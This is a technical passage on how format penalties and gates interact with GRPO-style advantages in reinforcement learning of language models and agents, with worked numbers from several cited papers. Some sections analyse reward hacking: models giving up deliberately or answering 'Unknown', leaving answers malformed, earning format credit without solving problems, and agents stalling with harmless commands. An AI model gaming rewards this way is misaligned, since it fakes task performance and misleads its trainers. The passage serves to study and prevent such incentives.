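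The main argument for a gate is that an application may be unable to use a malformed answer, even a correct one. Without a gate, the checker also needs a rule for picking the final answer when a loosely formatted response contains several numbers, and a lenient rule could reward a model for listing candidates.

The penalty does the most harm early in training, when malformed answers are common and correct ones are rare. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and half of those are malformed. The share that can earn the full reward falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one that can earn it falls from 81% to 56%.

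### When malformed output scores higher than a wrong answer

A gate is supposed to give malformed output the lowest reward, but this can fail if wrong answers also get a negative reward. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to alternate between ordinary reasoning and formal checks that a program runs. A correct answer gets $W$, minus a deduction for excess length, and a wrong one gets $-W$. Both also get a score for structure. A response without an extractable answer or a closing tag gets $-\beta W$ instead, and one that times out or repeats itself endlessly gets the larger penalty $-\gamma W$.

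Cao and colleagues intend format to take priority over correctness, but the ranking depends on $\beta$. If the structure score is $S$, malformed output ranks below a wrong answer only if

$$\beta > 1 - \frac{S}{W}.$$

Suppose $W = 1$, $S = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and ignore the length deduction. A wrong answer gets −0.9 and a malformed one gets −0.5. If a model gives a properly formatted answer that is correct with probability $p$, its average reward is $2p - 0.9$. When $p$ is below 0.2, the model gets a higher average reward by leaving the answer out. Setting $\beta$ above 0.9 removes this incentive.

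Models learn to give up when a reward favors it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. One of their rewards was $1 - 2(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-2c^2$ for a wrong one. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earned about 0, while an honest attempt with a chance of success below 50% earned a negative reward on average.

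With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B solved none of the easier problems in DeepMath, a set of hard math questions, compared with 53% under a plain correctness reward. On the hardest questions in a reading test with some sources removed, accuracy was 9.6% instead of 21.0%. Some responses simply answered "Unknown". Halving the confidence penalties removed the incentive to give up, and the model solved 51% of the easier DeepMath problems. The model had given up by answering wrongly rather than by breaking the format, but a badly set format penalty creates a similar incentive.

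### Why the size of the penalty can disappear

With GRPO, a designer who chooses a small penalty may still get a strong effect. Suppose a group contains eight wrong answers, and one of them is malformed. Under a penalty of 0.2, the rewards are seven zeros and one −0.2. The mean is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.066, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{malformed}} = \frac{-0.2 + 0.025}{0.066} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{well-formed}} = \frac{0 + 0.025}{0.066} \approx +0.38.$$

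A penalty of 0.01 produces the same two advantages as a penalty of 100, just as a bonus for code that runs has the same effect at any size when no program solves the problem. A group with seven correct answers and one wrong one also gets these advantages under a plain 1/0 reward. A group with only wrong answers therefore trains the model on format alone, as strongly as another group would train it on correctness.

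The size of the penalty matters again once the group contains a success. The table shows the advantages in a group with one correct answer, six well-formed wrong answers and one malformed wrong answer.

| Penalty | Correct | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.2 | +2.60 | −0.29 | −0.87 |
| 1 | +2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 2 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −2.40 |

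With a penalty of 0.2, the correct answer has by far the largest advantage in absolute value. With a penalty of 2, the malformed answer does, and training also reinforces the well-formed wrong answers, because the penalty makes the group's mean reward negative and their reward of zero is above it. This happens whenever the penalties in a group add up to more than the rewards for correct answers. In a group with one correct answer and four malformed wrong ones, any penalty above 0.25 is enough.

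A formula from Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, explains the difference between the two groups. TEMPO trains models to predict past events, such as which stocks did best, using only information available before a given date. Zhang and Stadie worked out how GRPO weights two rewards that a designer adds together. Here, one reward is correctness $C$ and the other is $dF$, where $F$ is 1 for a well-formed answer and 0 otherwise. The combined advantage is

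$$A_i = \frac{S_C}{S_R}\,A_i^{C} + \frac{d\,S_F}{S_R}\,A_i^{F}.$$

$A_i^C$ and $A_i^F$ are the advantages GRPO would compute from correctness alone and from format alone. $S_C$, $S_F$ and $S_R$ are the group's standard deviations for correctness, format and the total reward. With a penalty of $d = 0.2$ and one correct answer in the group, the weights are 0.95 for correctness and 0.19 for format. If every answer is wrong, $S_C$ is zero and $S_R$ equals $d\,S_F$, so format gets a weight of 1 for any $d$.

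Groups like this can be common on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers are malformed. About 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, and 56% of those contain at least one malformed answer. So the model learns only about format from about 48% of all groups, while only 15% contain a correct answer.

Filtering out uninformative groups does not necessarily remove groups with no correct answers. *Magistral*'s filter keeps a group of wrong answers if just one is malformed, because the rewards then differ. A filter based only on correctness would discard the group.

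But discarding these groups does not always help. If a model boxes only 10% of its answers and 10% of those are correct, about 1% of its attempts can earn the full reward, and only 15% of groups of 16 contain a success. Once the model boxes every answer, with the same accuracy, 81% of groups do. Training on groups that provide a signal only about format can teach the model to box its answers before it has produced any boxed correct answer.

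They do more harm after the model has mostly learned the format. In a group of 16 wrong answers, a single malformed one gets an advantage of −3.87, even though the model may have little left to learn about formatting. The malformed answer may also contain the best mathematics in the group, such as an unboxed 117 among boxed answers of 118. And since well-formed wrong answers get a positive advantage in such groups, a model can get credit for formatting without solving anything.

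### Keeping the penalty in proportion

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. Tan and colleagues trained their models this way. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, where they trained a Qwen reasoning model to answer factual questions. The table shows the effect for a penalty of 0.2.

| Group of eight | Correct | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
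|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answer | none in the group | +0.025 | −0.175 |
| One correct answer | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the absolute advantages sum to 0.35 in the all-wrong group and 1.8 in the group with a success, compared with 5.3 and 5.2 under GRPO. The all-wrong group therefore has about a fifth of the other group's influence. Doubling the penalty doubles the all-wrong group's advantages. The drawback is that rare successes lose the extra weight that GRPO gives them.

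Mistral subtracts the group mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of all the advantages in a minibatch (part of the training batch). Suppose half the groups in a minibatch each have four correct answers with a reward of 1.0 and four wrong answers with a reward of 0.1. Each of the other groups has seven well-formed wrong answers with a reward of 0.1 and one malformed answer with a reward of 0. After the division, the correct answers have an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong answers in the same groups have −1.41, while the malformed answers have only −0.27.

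If no group in the minibatch contains a success, however, rewards differ only because of format. Dividing by the minibatch's standard deviation then enlarges these differences just as GRPO does, and each malformed answer again gets an advantage of −2.65. So *Magistral*'s normalization keeps the format penalty in proportion only while the model is solving some of the problems.

Another remedy is to normalize correctness and format separately and then add the two advantages. Lu and colleagues describe GDPO, a method from January 2026, as one that does this. Separate normalization alone does not solve the problem of the all-wrong group, because the correctness advantages are all zero and the format advantages are still −2.65 and +0.38.

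The trainer can control how much format matters by multiplying the format advantage by a weight after normalization. With a weight of 0.2, the malformed answer in the all-wrong group gets −0.53 and the others get +0.08. In the group with one correct answer, the correct answer gets +2.72, the well-formed wrong ones get −0.30 and the malformed one gets −0.91. These values are close to GRPO's for a penalty of 0.2, so the weight has little effect on groups with a correct answer and a large effect on groups without one. Dividing the combined advantages by their standard deviation within the group would cancel the weight in the all-wrong group and return the malformed answer's advantage to −2.65.

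### Computing the penalty from the group

Zhang and Stadie instead keep malformed answers out of the reward comparison. They compute advantages for the valid answers and then assign the malformed ones a separate advantage. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of valid answers' advantages, this is

$$f_{\text{pen}} = \max\big(\min(\mathbf{a}) - 1,\; -5\max(\mathbf{a})\big).$$

The first term puts a malformed answer 1 below the worst valid one. The second caps the penalty at five times the largest positive advantage. Without the cap, format would account for most of the update from a group whose valid answers have only small positive advantages.

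The table applies the formula to groups of eight answers, one of them malformed, using a 1/0 reward and ordinary GRPO advantages for the seven valid answers. It leaves out TEMPO's additional adjustment to advantages, which uses a baseline computed over the whole batch. The last column shows the advantage GRPO would give the malformed answer under a fixed penalty of 0.2, assuming the answer is also wrong.

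| Valid answers | Their advantages | TEMPO | GRPO, penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong | 0 | 0 | −2.65 |
| One correct, six wrong | +2.45 and −0.41 | −1.41 | −0.87 |
| Six correct, one wrong | +0.41 and −2.45 | −2.04 | −1.93 |

In the first group, the cap is zero, so the malformed answer gets no penalty and the model learns nothing from the group. This prevents the model from learning format alone from an all-wrong group, but it also prevents it from learning the format on problems it cannot solve. In the second group, the worst valid answer gets −0.41, and the malformed one gets 1 less.

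In the third group, the cap limits the penalty to −2.04, so the malformed answer scores higher than the wrong one, which gets −2.45. The formula therefore does not guarantee Zhang and Stadie's claim that malformed answers always end up strictly below the worst valid one. With a 1/0 reward, the order reverses when correct answers outnumber valid but wrong ones by more than five to one. This probably does little harm, because the model already solves such problems most of the time.

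A separate rule for groups with few valid answers could matter more. Zhang and Stadie skip a group if it has no valid answers. If exactly one answer is valid, it gets an advantage of 0 and each malformed answer gets −1. So in a group with seven malformed answers and one correct, well-formed answer, the well-formed answer gets no direct reinforcement. With a penalty of 0.2, GRPO would give that answer an advantage of +2.65 if the malformed answers were all wrong. TEMPO's rule therefore suits a model that already follows the format fairly well.

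TEMPO also reduces the penalty for long malformed answers, since these often contain useful reasoning and break the required JSON format only at the end. The penalty is multiplied by $\max(1 - 0.5\ell,\ 0.3)$, where $\ell$ rises from 0 to 1 as the response approaches 32,000 characters. At that length, the formula leaves half the penalty, although Zhang and Stadie give the figure as 30%.

### Evidence on the size of the penalty

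TEMPO's development included failures with both weak and strong penalties. In the first version, Zhang and Stadie combined the rewards into a single number. The share of malformed outputs rose from 2% to over 90% by step 200. They attribute this to a penalty too weak to counter the reward for avoiding information from after the cutoff date.

The second version had no cap on the penalty. On one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, training began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63. Negative advantages were between 11 and 99 times as large as positive ones. The third version added the cap, and training no longer degenerated in this way.

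The cap was only one of several changes. Zhang and Stadie also reduced the penalty for long answers, removed other weights, lowered the sampling temperature, and loosened the limit on how far each update could raise a token's probability. Their account is good evidence that a penalty can be too weak or too strong, but it does not show how much the cap contributed. The tasks also required forecasts in a complicated JSON format, which is harder to follow than putting a number in a box.

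Tan and colleagues used a format reward of 0.1 or 0.5 for Qwen3-4B but 5 for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, because a large reward reduced the risk that Gemma's training would collapse. Since they did not divide by the standard deviation, the size of the reward directly affected the updates.

A format reward of 5 is five times the most an answer could earn for correctness and confidence together. For example, before the format reward is added, one correct answer might earn 1, while six well-formed wrong answers and one malformed answer each earn 0.

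| Format reward | Correct | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.89 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| 5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −4.50 |

With a reward of 5, avoiding malformed output dominates the update, and even the wrong answers get a positive advantage. That may be acceptable if the alternative is a collapse that ends the run. But the finding comes from observing training, not from a controlled comparison of format rewards, and Gemma differed from the Qwen models in other ways. Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen models with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, but trained Gemma with DAPO because it was more stable, and only on the reading questions.

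Smaller format rewards did not always produce reliable formatting either. Qwen3-4B often produced invalid output on DeepMath, which lowered its accuracy and distorted the confidence results. The right size seems to depend on the model and the format, so a value from one training run is only a starting point for another.

### Evidence on how strict the format should be

Lu and colleagues tested many formats because their method, PrAg-PO, varies the prompt during training. They used 13 prompt templates for two of their models and 35 for a third, each with its own format reward. For a template with four tags, the model typically gets 0.25 for each tag that appears exactly once and 0 for each tag that is missing or repeated. The reward does not check the order of the tags, but the models learned the correct order anyway.

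Lu and colleagues report that simple additive rewards, which add up credit for individual tags, often worked best, while complicated conditions and pattern matching could reduce accuracy. They give no accuracy figures for this comparison. The finding is about how to add up credit for tags, so it does not show that a bonus works better than a gate.

Partial credit for tags is also less gradual than it looks under GRPO, which Lu and colleagues use. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one lacks a single tag, that answer gets 0.75 for format and the others get 1. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had lacked all four tags. Partial credit makes a difference only when rewards in the group also differ in other ways.

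Lu and colleagues used a strict format reward to stop a model from adding gibberish after its answer. The reward was 1 if fewer than 70 characters followed the last boxed answer and 0 otherwise. They found that this could cause early collapse and a large drop in accuracy.

One possible reason is the weight of the rule. Seventy characters is about one short sentence, so a correct answer followed by a brief explanation could lose the whole format reward. If accuracy and format count equally, that answer earns 1, the same as a wrong answer that ends at the box. The length of the ending also doesn't affect whether the checker can find the answer, because the box is there either way. A penalty of less than 1 for long endings would have kept the correct answer's reward higher than the wrong one's, though Lu and colleagues did not report testing this.

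Removing format rewards altogether also hurt PrAg-PO. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same varied templates but rewarded only accuracy, the model mostly did not follow the instructions and reasoned in its usual free form. Accuracy was consistently lower than with format rewards, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps instead of continuing past 2,000.

This experiment supports using format rewards to make a model follow many different templates. It is weaker evidence for using them in the usual case, where there is only one format and the model already follows it. It does suggest that weighting accuracy and format equally need not ruin training, even though a correct but malformed answer can then earn the same reward as a wrong but well-formed one. Lu and colleagues note that models learn formats quickly, and once every answer in a group is well-formed, the format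 reward cancels out.

A format enforcer, software that blocks any token that would break the required structure, may not remove the need for a penalty. Tan and colleagues found that an enforcer made Gemma's rate of invalid output worse. They did not isolate the cause, but an enforcer can push the model into text that it would rarely write on its own, and a response that follows the structure token by token can still run out of space before it is complete. Even if enforcement works during training, every answer in the group is then well-formed and the format reward has no effect, so the model may never learn to produce the format without the enforcer.

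## Applying the penalty in tasks with several turns

When a task calls for a single answer, a format violation usually fails the whole attempt, because the checker has nothing to grade. An agent, meaning a model that acts repeatedly and receives the result of each action, can recover from a violation. If software cannot read one of the agent's commands, the environment typically stays the same, and the agent has one fewer turn to finish the task.

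The final reward also gives little information about which turn went wrong. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One attempt, or episode, can last 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. Because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole episode, a successful episode reinforces any unreadable commands in it along with the command that completed the task.

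### Three tries at a program

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early design from Meta, trained Llama models to repair their own programs. The model gets up to three tries at a contest problem. After each try, the checker runs the program on a few public tests. If any fail, the model sees the error and writes a new version. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has used its third try. The verdict also depends on private tests. The model never sees their expected outputs, so it cannot copy them.

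The reward for the response at turn $t$, leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the episode ends and all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if the episode ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the response does not contain valid code.} \end{cases}$$

Gehring and colleagues added the last line because models in their first experiments sometimes wrote invalid code before the final response. They dropped it for single-turn training, where a response without valid code already earns −1. The table therefore applies the penalty only to responses before the last and, as they did, adds up the rewards without discounting.

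| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| First program passes all tests | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, then a full solution | 1.0 |
| No valid code, then a full solution | 0.8 |
| No valid code twice, then a full solution | 0.6 |
| First program passes the public tests but fails a private one | −1.0 |
| Three wrong programs | −1.0 |
| No valid code, then two wrong programs | −1.2 |
| No valid code twice, then a wrong program | −1.4 |

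The worst solved episode earns 0.6 and the best failed one earns −1.0, so every solved episode beats every failed one. In general, this holds if

$$m\,d < R_{\text{solved}} - R_{\text{failed}},$$

where $d$ is the penalty and $m$ is the largest number of penalties that a solved episode can contain. Here $m$ is 2 and the penalties add up to at most 0.4, well below the difference of 2 between success and failure. With the same rewards, an episode would need ten invalid responses before a solution to fall to the level of a failure.

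The final reward alone might not discourage invalid code. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, for an expected return of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and an invalid first response lowers its chance to 25%, for an expected return of −0.5. Without the penalty, the invalid response gets an advantage of +1.4 if the model recovers and −0.6 if it doesn't. The average is only −0.1, which is hard to detect when individual results vary this much. The penalty lowers each of these values by 0.2, which triples the average to −0.3.

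The penalty also affects only the turns that could have caused it. Gehring and colleagues used PPO with a value function that makes one prediction per turn, and the advantage at each turn counts only the rewards from that turn onwards. A penalty at turn 2 therefore lowers the advantages of turns 1 and 2 but not that of turn 3.

### What RLEF's results show about the penalty

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in the test set of CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. Each model writes at most three programs per problem, either one after another with feedback or independently.

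| Model and setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, with feedback | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, independent tries | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with feedback | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, independent tries | 11.8 | 9.7 |

Before training, feedback hardly helped the larger model and seemed to hurt the smaller one, which often repeated the same program. After training, both did much better with feedback than without it. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with errors from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired fewer programs, so they were using the feedback and not just writing more varied programs.

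The penalty probably did not cause the 8B model's decline on independent tries. Single-turn training, which had no such penalty, produced a similar decline, from 11.6% to 9.9% in a separate set of measurements. The decline also may not generalize to other problems. On the validation problems, the multi-turn model's score on independent tries rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, although Gehring and colleagues used those problems to choose the checkpoint, which tends to raise the score.

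None of the experiments by Gehring and colleagues isolates the effect of the penalty. Withholding the feedback during training lowered the 8B model's score from 16.0% to 10.9%, and predicting a value for every token instead of every turn lowered it to 13.7%, but both versions kept the penalty. Single-turn training removed the penalty, but it also removed the feedback and the later tries. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the invalid code they saw in their early runs, and they do not report how common it was or how much it fell.

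### How small charges add up

An agent with 50 turns can accumulate many more penalties than one with three tries. Feng and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for each invalid action. They limited episodes to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online store. The table compares their scale with one that gives only 1 for success. On both scales, a failed episode without invalid actions receives 0.

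| Invalid actions before success | Success earns 10 | Success earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| 49 | 5.1 | −3.9 |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that succeeds with its last possible action after 49 invalid ones still earns far more than one that fails. If success earns only 1, ten invalid actions cancel the reward, and an agent that makes more than ten would have earned more by failing without any invalid actions. An episode of 50 invalid actions receives a total penalty of 5, five times the reward for success. Copying the penalty of 0.1 into a system with a reward of 1 therefore makes it ten times as strong relative to the reward. The penalty would have to be 0.01 to keep the original proportion.

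A penalty that is too strong can teach an agent to stop early. Suppose an agent that continues for $n$ more turns finishes the task with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of those turns is malformed. If giving up earns 0, continuing has a higher expected return only if

$$p > \frac{n\,q\,d}{R_{\text{solved}}}.$$

If an agent has 50 turns left and produces malformed output in 20% of them, a penalty of 0.1 each time gives an expected total penalty of 1. If the reward for success is also 1, the agent breaks even by continuing only if it is certain to succeed. With a reward of 10, it breaks even at a 10% chance of success. Early in training, an agent makes many formatting mistakes and seldom succeeds, so it is most likely to learn to give up then, before it has learned the task.

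Whether an agent can give up depends on the environment. In WebShop, it can end the episode by buying the first product it finds. In RLEF, a model writing a program can't stop early unless the program passes the public tests. ALFWorld has no command for quitting, but it allows "look" and "inventory", which are always readable and accomplish little. An agent that repeats them for 50 turns fails the task without incurring the penalty for malformed output.

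The incentive weakens as the agent learns the format. If 2% of its turns are malformed, the required chance of success falls to 10% when the reward for success is 1, and to 1% when the reward is 10. A large per-turn penalty is therefore less risky for a model that already formats its actions reliably.

### Charging once for the whole episode

A designer can also deduct the same amount from every episode with at least one malformed turn, no matter how many there are. A successful episode then always scores higher than a failed one, as long as the deduction is smaller than the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

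A disadvantage of applying a single penalty per episode is that, in long episodes, the average penalty barely falls when the agent improves. If 5% of an agent's turns are malformed, independently of one another, about 92% of its 50-turn episodes contain at least one malformed turn. If the agent improves to 3%, the share is still 78%. With a single penalty of 0.1, the average per episode falls only from 0.092 to 0.078, whereas with a penalty of 0.1 for each malformed turn it falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Under a single penalty, malformed turns after the first also add no further penalty, although they still waste turns.

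In *T2PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.1 from the final task reward when an output breaks the required format. They trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and questions that require a search engine. Each turn must contain a reasoning section and an action section, and two validators check it. The strict one requires exactly one opening and one closing tag for each section and rejects characters from other languages. If an output passes, the environment receives the action and there is no penalty.

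If an output fails the strict check, a relaxed validator looks for the first action section, extracts the action if it finds one, and marks the output as malformed. Otherwise, the software stores a placeholder. A shopping agent that forgets to close its reasoning section can therefore still buy the right product and incur only the 0.1 penalty. This is more lenient than a gate, which would discard the purchase because of the missing tag.

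The formula for this deduction does not specify whether to subtract 0.1 once per episode or once for each malformed turn. The difference matters more than usual because the relaxed validator lets malformed turns advance the task, so all 15 turns of a successful WebShop episode could be malformed. If success earns 1, that episode earns 0.9 with a single deduction and −0.5 with a deduction for each turn.

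The scale of the task reward is also unclear. The paper's formula for WebShop gives a reward of at most 1, so the task score, which the paper defines as ten times the average reward, should not exceed 10. However, the paper reports a score of 93.84. That score would be possible if the reward for success were 10, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and then even 15 penalties would leave a reward of 8.5.

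Subtracting the penalty at the end also changes how much it lowers each turn's return, because T2PO discounts later rewards when it computes these returns. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value Feng and colleagues use, deducting 0.1 at the end of a 15-turn task lowers the return of turn 15 by 0.1 but that of turn 1 by only 0.049. If only turn 1 was malformed, its return falls about half as much as that of the well-formed last turn. Subtracting the penalty at the turn where the violation occurs would lower the return of turn 1 by the full 0.1 and leave the returns of later turns unchanged.

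T2PO prevents some violations mechanically. A response has a limit of 500 tokens, and an agent that uses them all on reasoning never acts. When the reasoning reaches 450 tokens, or when a measure of the model's uncertainty stops changing, the software inserts the tags that end the reasoning and open the action. Removing this intervention lowered the success rate on WebShop from 81.64% to 73.27%. But the intervention also cuts off redundant reasoning, so better formatting may account for only part of the difference.

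Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning mattered even more. Wang and colleagues had the model attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned it on the episodes that scored above a threshold. Without this stage, the success rate was 61.32%. They credit the fine-tuning with more accurate formatting and fewer malformed actions at the start of training, though training on high-scoring episodes also teaches the model how to shop. They applied the same penalty to T2PO and to all the methods they trained for comparison, so their results do not show whether the penalty helped.

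### Ending the episode at the first malformed turn

The strictest rule stops the episode at the first malformed turn and gives it a reward of zero. This extends the format gate to a whole episode. The table compares this rule with the other two, for a penalty of 0.1, a reward of 1 for success and a limit of 50 turns.

| What the agent does | Charge per turn | Charge per episode | Halt with zero |
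|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with no malformed turns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Succeeds after 3 malformed turns | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Succeeds after 20 malformed turns | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fails with no malformed turns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails with 50 malformed turns | −5.0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Under the rule in the last column, the agent cannot recover from a malformed turn. Ending the episode there saves the compute needed to generate the remaining turns, and penalties cannot accumulate. But the longer an episode is, the less likely the agent is to reach its end. If 2% of turns are malformed, 94% of three-turn episodes have no violation, compared with 74% of 15-turn episodes and 36% of 50-turn ones. An agent that would otherwise solve 10% of its 50-turn tasks would get a reward on fewer than 4%, if violations and success were independent. As with a gate on single answers, the loss of rewards is greatest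 early in training.

Zero is also the wrong value if failures earn less than zero. RLEF gives a reward of 1 for a solved problem and −1 for a failure. Its trained 70B model solves about 40% of the test problems, so its average return is about 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If a response without valid code ended the episode with a reward of 0, the model would earn more on average by writing no code. The reward for ending the episode this way would have to be −1 or less to remove that incentive.

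A related approach discards episodes with malformed turns instead of giving them a low reward. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that removes episodes with invalid or empty actions, as an alternative to T2PO's own controls. It reached a success rate of 76.20% on WebShop, compared with 73.83% for Feng and colleagues' method in the main comparison. The 73.83% figure varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Discarding these episodes also prevents the model from learning from successes that came after a malformed turn.

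### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues, makes it easier to identify a bad turn in a good episode. It first computes an ordinary advantage for the whole episode. It then finds moments in the group's episodes when the environment was in exactly the same state, compares the actions taken there to get a second advantage, and adds this to the first. Malformed turns suit this comparison well because a command that changes nothing leaves the agent in the same state, so its next action can be compared with the malformed one.

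For example, a shopping agent might reach a page where one click completes the task. In one episode, it writes an invalid command, remains on the page and then clicks correctly. In another, it clicks the wrong link from the same page and fails. With GiGPO's discount factor of 0.95, the correct click has a return of 10 and the wrong one a return of 0. The invalid command has a return of −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. Without division by the standard deviation, the three advantages are

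| Action | Discounted return | Advantage from the shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct click | 10.0 | +3.53 |
| Invalid command, then recovery | 9.4 | +2.93 |
| Wrong link | 0 | −6.47 |

Plain GRPO would give the invalid command and the correct click the same advantage. GiGPO gives the correct click a higher advantage, although the invalid command still gets credit for the recovery that followed. Discounting accounts for 0.5 of the difference in return, and the penalty for only 0.1. The penalty makes up a larger share of the difference when the reward is further away. If the correct action is 20 turns from the reward, its return is about 3.6, so wasting a turn lowers the return by only 0.18 through discounting, and the penalty lowers it by another 0.1.

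Averaged over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO solved 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 72.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Both methods used the same penalty, so the gains are evidence for better assignment of credit to turns but not for any particular penalty size.

The frequency with which states recur during training is a rough measure of wasted turns. In ALFWorld, about 22% of states appeared ten or more times within a group of eight episodes at iteration 10, compared with about 15% at iteration 75. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to fewer invalid actions and dead ends. Because the count doesn't separate the two, recording invalid actions directly would be a better way to tell whether the format is improving.

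### Collapse with a format penalty in place

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.1 from the reward for outputs with missing reasoning or answer tags. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and three simple games, with at most five turns per episode. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and any other outcome gives 0. Even if the penalty applied on every turn, it would total at most 0.5, so a successful episode would still receive a higher reward than a failed one.

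The penalty is less suited to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each move also lowers the reward by 0.1, and the agent can make up to five moves per turn and ten per episode. If a malformed turn makes no moves, it lowers the reward by 0.1, while a well-formed turn with five moves lowers it by 0.5. An agent that cannot solve a puzzle would lose 0.5 by writing five malformed turns and 1.0 by making ten useless moves. Wang and colleagues do not report that their agents learned to exploit this difference, but the possibility is why a designer has to compare the format penalty with the other penalties for acting.

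Training often collapsed despite the penalty. Early on, the models reasoned in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases and performed worse, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". Reasoning also became shorter, and in Sokoban the average length of the reasoning section fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that sparse, delayed rewards are the cause, because an agent that succeeds by trial and error gets the same reward as one that reasons well. Some agents received high rewards for episodes in which their reasoning was incoherent or described things that were not there.

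A penalty for missing tags cannot stop the reasoning from shrinking, since one meaningless sentence between the tags satisfies the rule. Sparse and delayed rewards probably don't fully explain the shrinking. Training also collapsed in a game where the agent chooses once between two slot machines and gets its reward immediately, and its reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18. Sokoban's rewards are not especially sparse either, because the agent is penalized for every move and gets a reward of 1 for each box on a target.

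Shorter reasoning did not always mean worse play. Models trained without a reasoning section solved 20.7% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 21.5% for models trained with one. When Wang and colleagues changed the symbols in the puzzle, the models trained without reasoning did better, solving 26.2% compared with 18.8%. But in the slot-machine game, the score fell from 100% to 81% without reasoning. The models for these games had only 0.5 billion parameters, so larger agents might make better use of the reasoning section.

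Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented some collapses by training only on the starting positions where rewards varied most between episodes. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top half prevented the collapse. Such a filter can also limit the influence of format. In a group of 16 Frozen Lake episodes, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.024 if all fail and one receives a penalty of 0.1, but 0.24 if one succeeds and none is penalized. If the format penalty is included when groups are ranked by this variation, groups that differ only in format usually rank near the bottom and are removed first.

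## Recognizing and repairing degenerate formatting

A format rule checks the structure of an output, so a model can satisfy it without solving more problems. For example, some agents kept their reasoning tags while the reasoning between the tags shrank. Degenerate formatting has several causes that need different repairs, and some of these causes look alike on a training dashboard.

### Format credit on problems the model cannot solve

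When a rule adds a format reward to a correctness reward, a model that cannot solve the problems can still raise its score by formatting its answers well. Verma's field guide says that in math training, the format reward usually climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near 0, so the total rises and the model appears to be learning. Verma gives no measurements for this case but says it causes the most frequently filed complaint in community forums.

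The average total reward is not enough to detect degenerate formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule that gives correctness and format equal weight. If each is worth 1, an average of 1.0 could mean that half the answers are correct and well-formed and the other half are neither, or that every answer is well-formed and none is correct. Distinguishing these cases requires logging the two rewards separately.

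Verma's fix is to multiply the format reward by correctness instead of adding it. This correctness gate is the reverse of a format gate. The table compares the two ways of using a format reward of 0.2, assuming the checker can find the answer.

| Outcome | Format reward added | Format reward gated by correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well-formed | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct, malformed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
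| Wrong, well-formed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 |

Without the gate, GRPO trains the model on format alone, at full strength, when every answer in a group is wrong. The gate prevents this but does not help the model solve problems. A run that seemed to be improving will now stay at zero reward, and the trainer still has to find easier problems or give the model a warm start. The model also learns nothing about the format from problems it cannot solve, so the gate suits models that already produce some correct answers the checker can read.

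Verma documents a related failure with figures from a real run. The reward for a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model was a weighted sum of five terms. The agent earned reward for overlap between its answer and the reference (an F1 score from 0 to 1) and for retrieving text that supported the answer. It lost reward for excess tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands.

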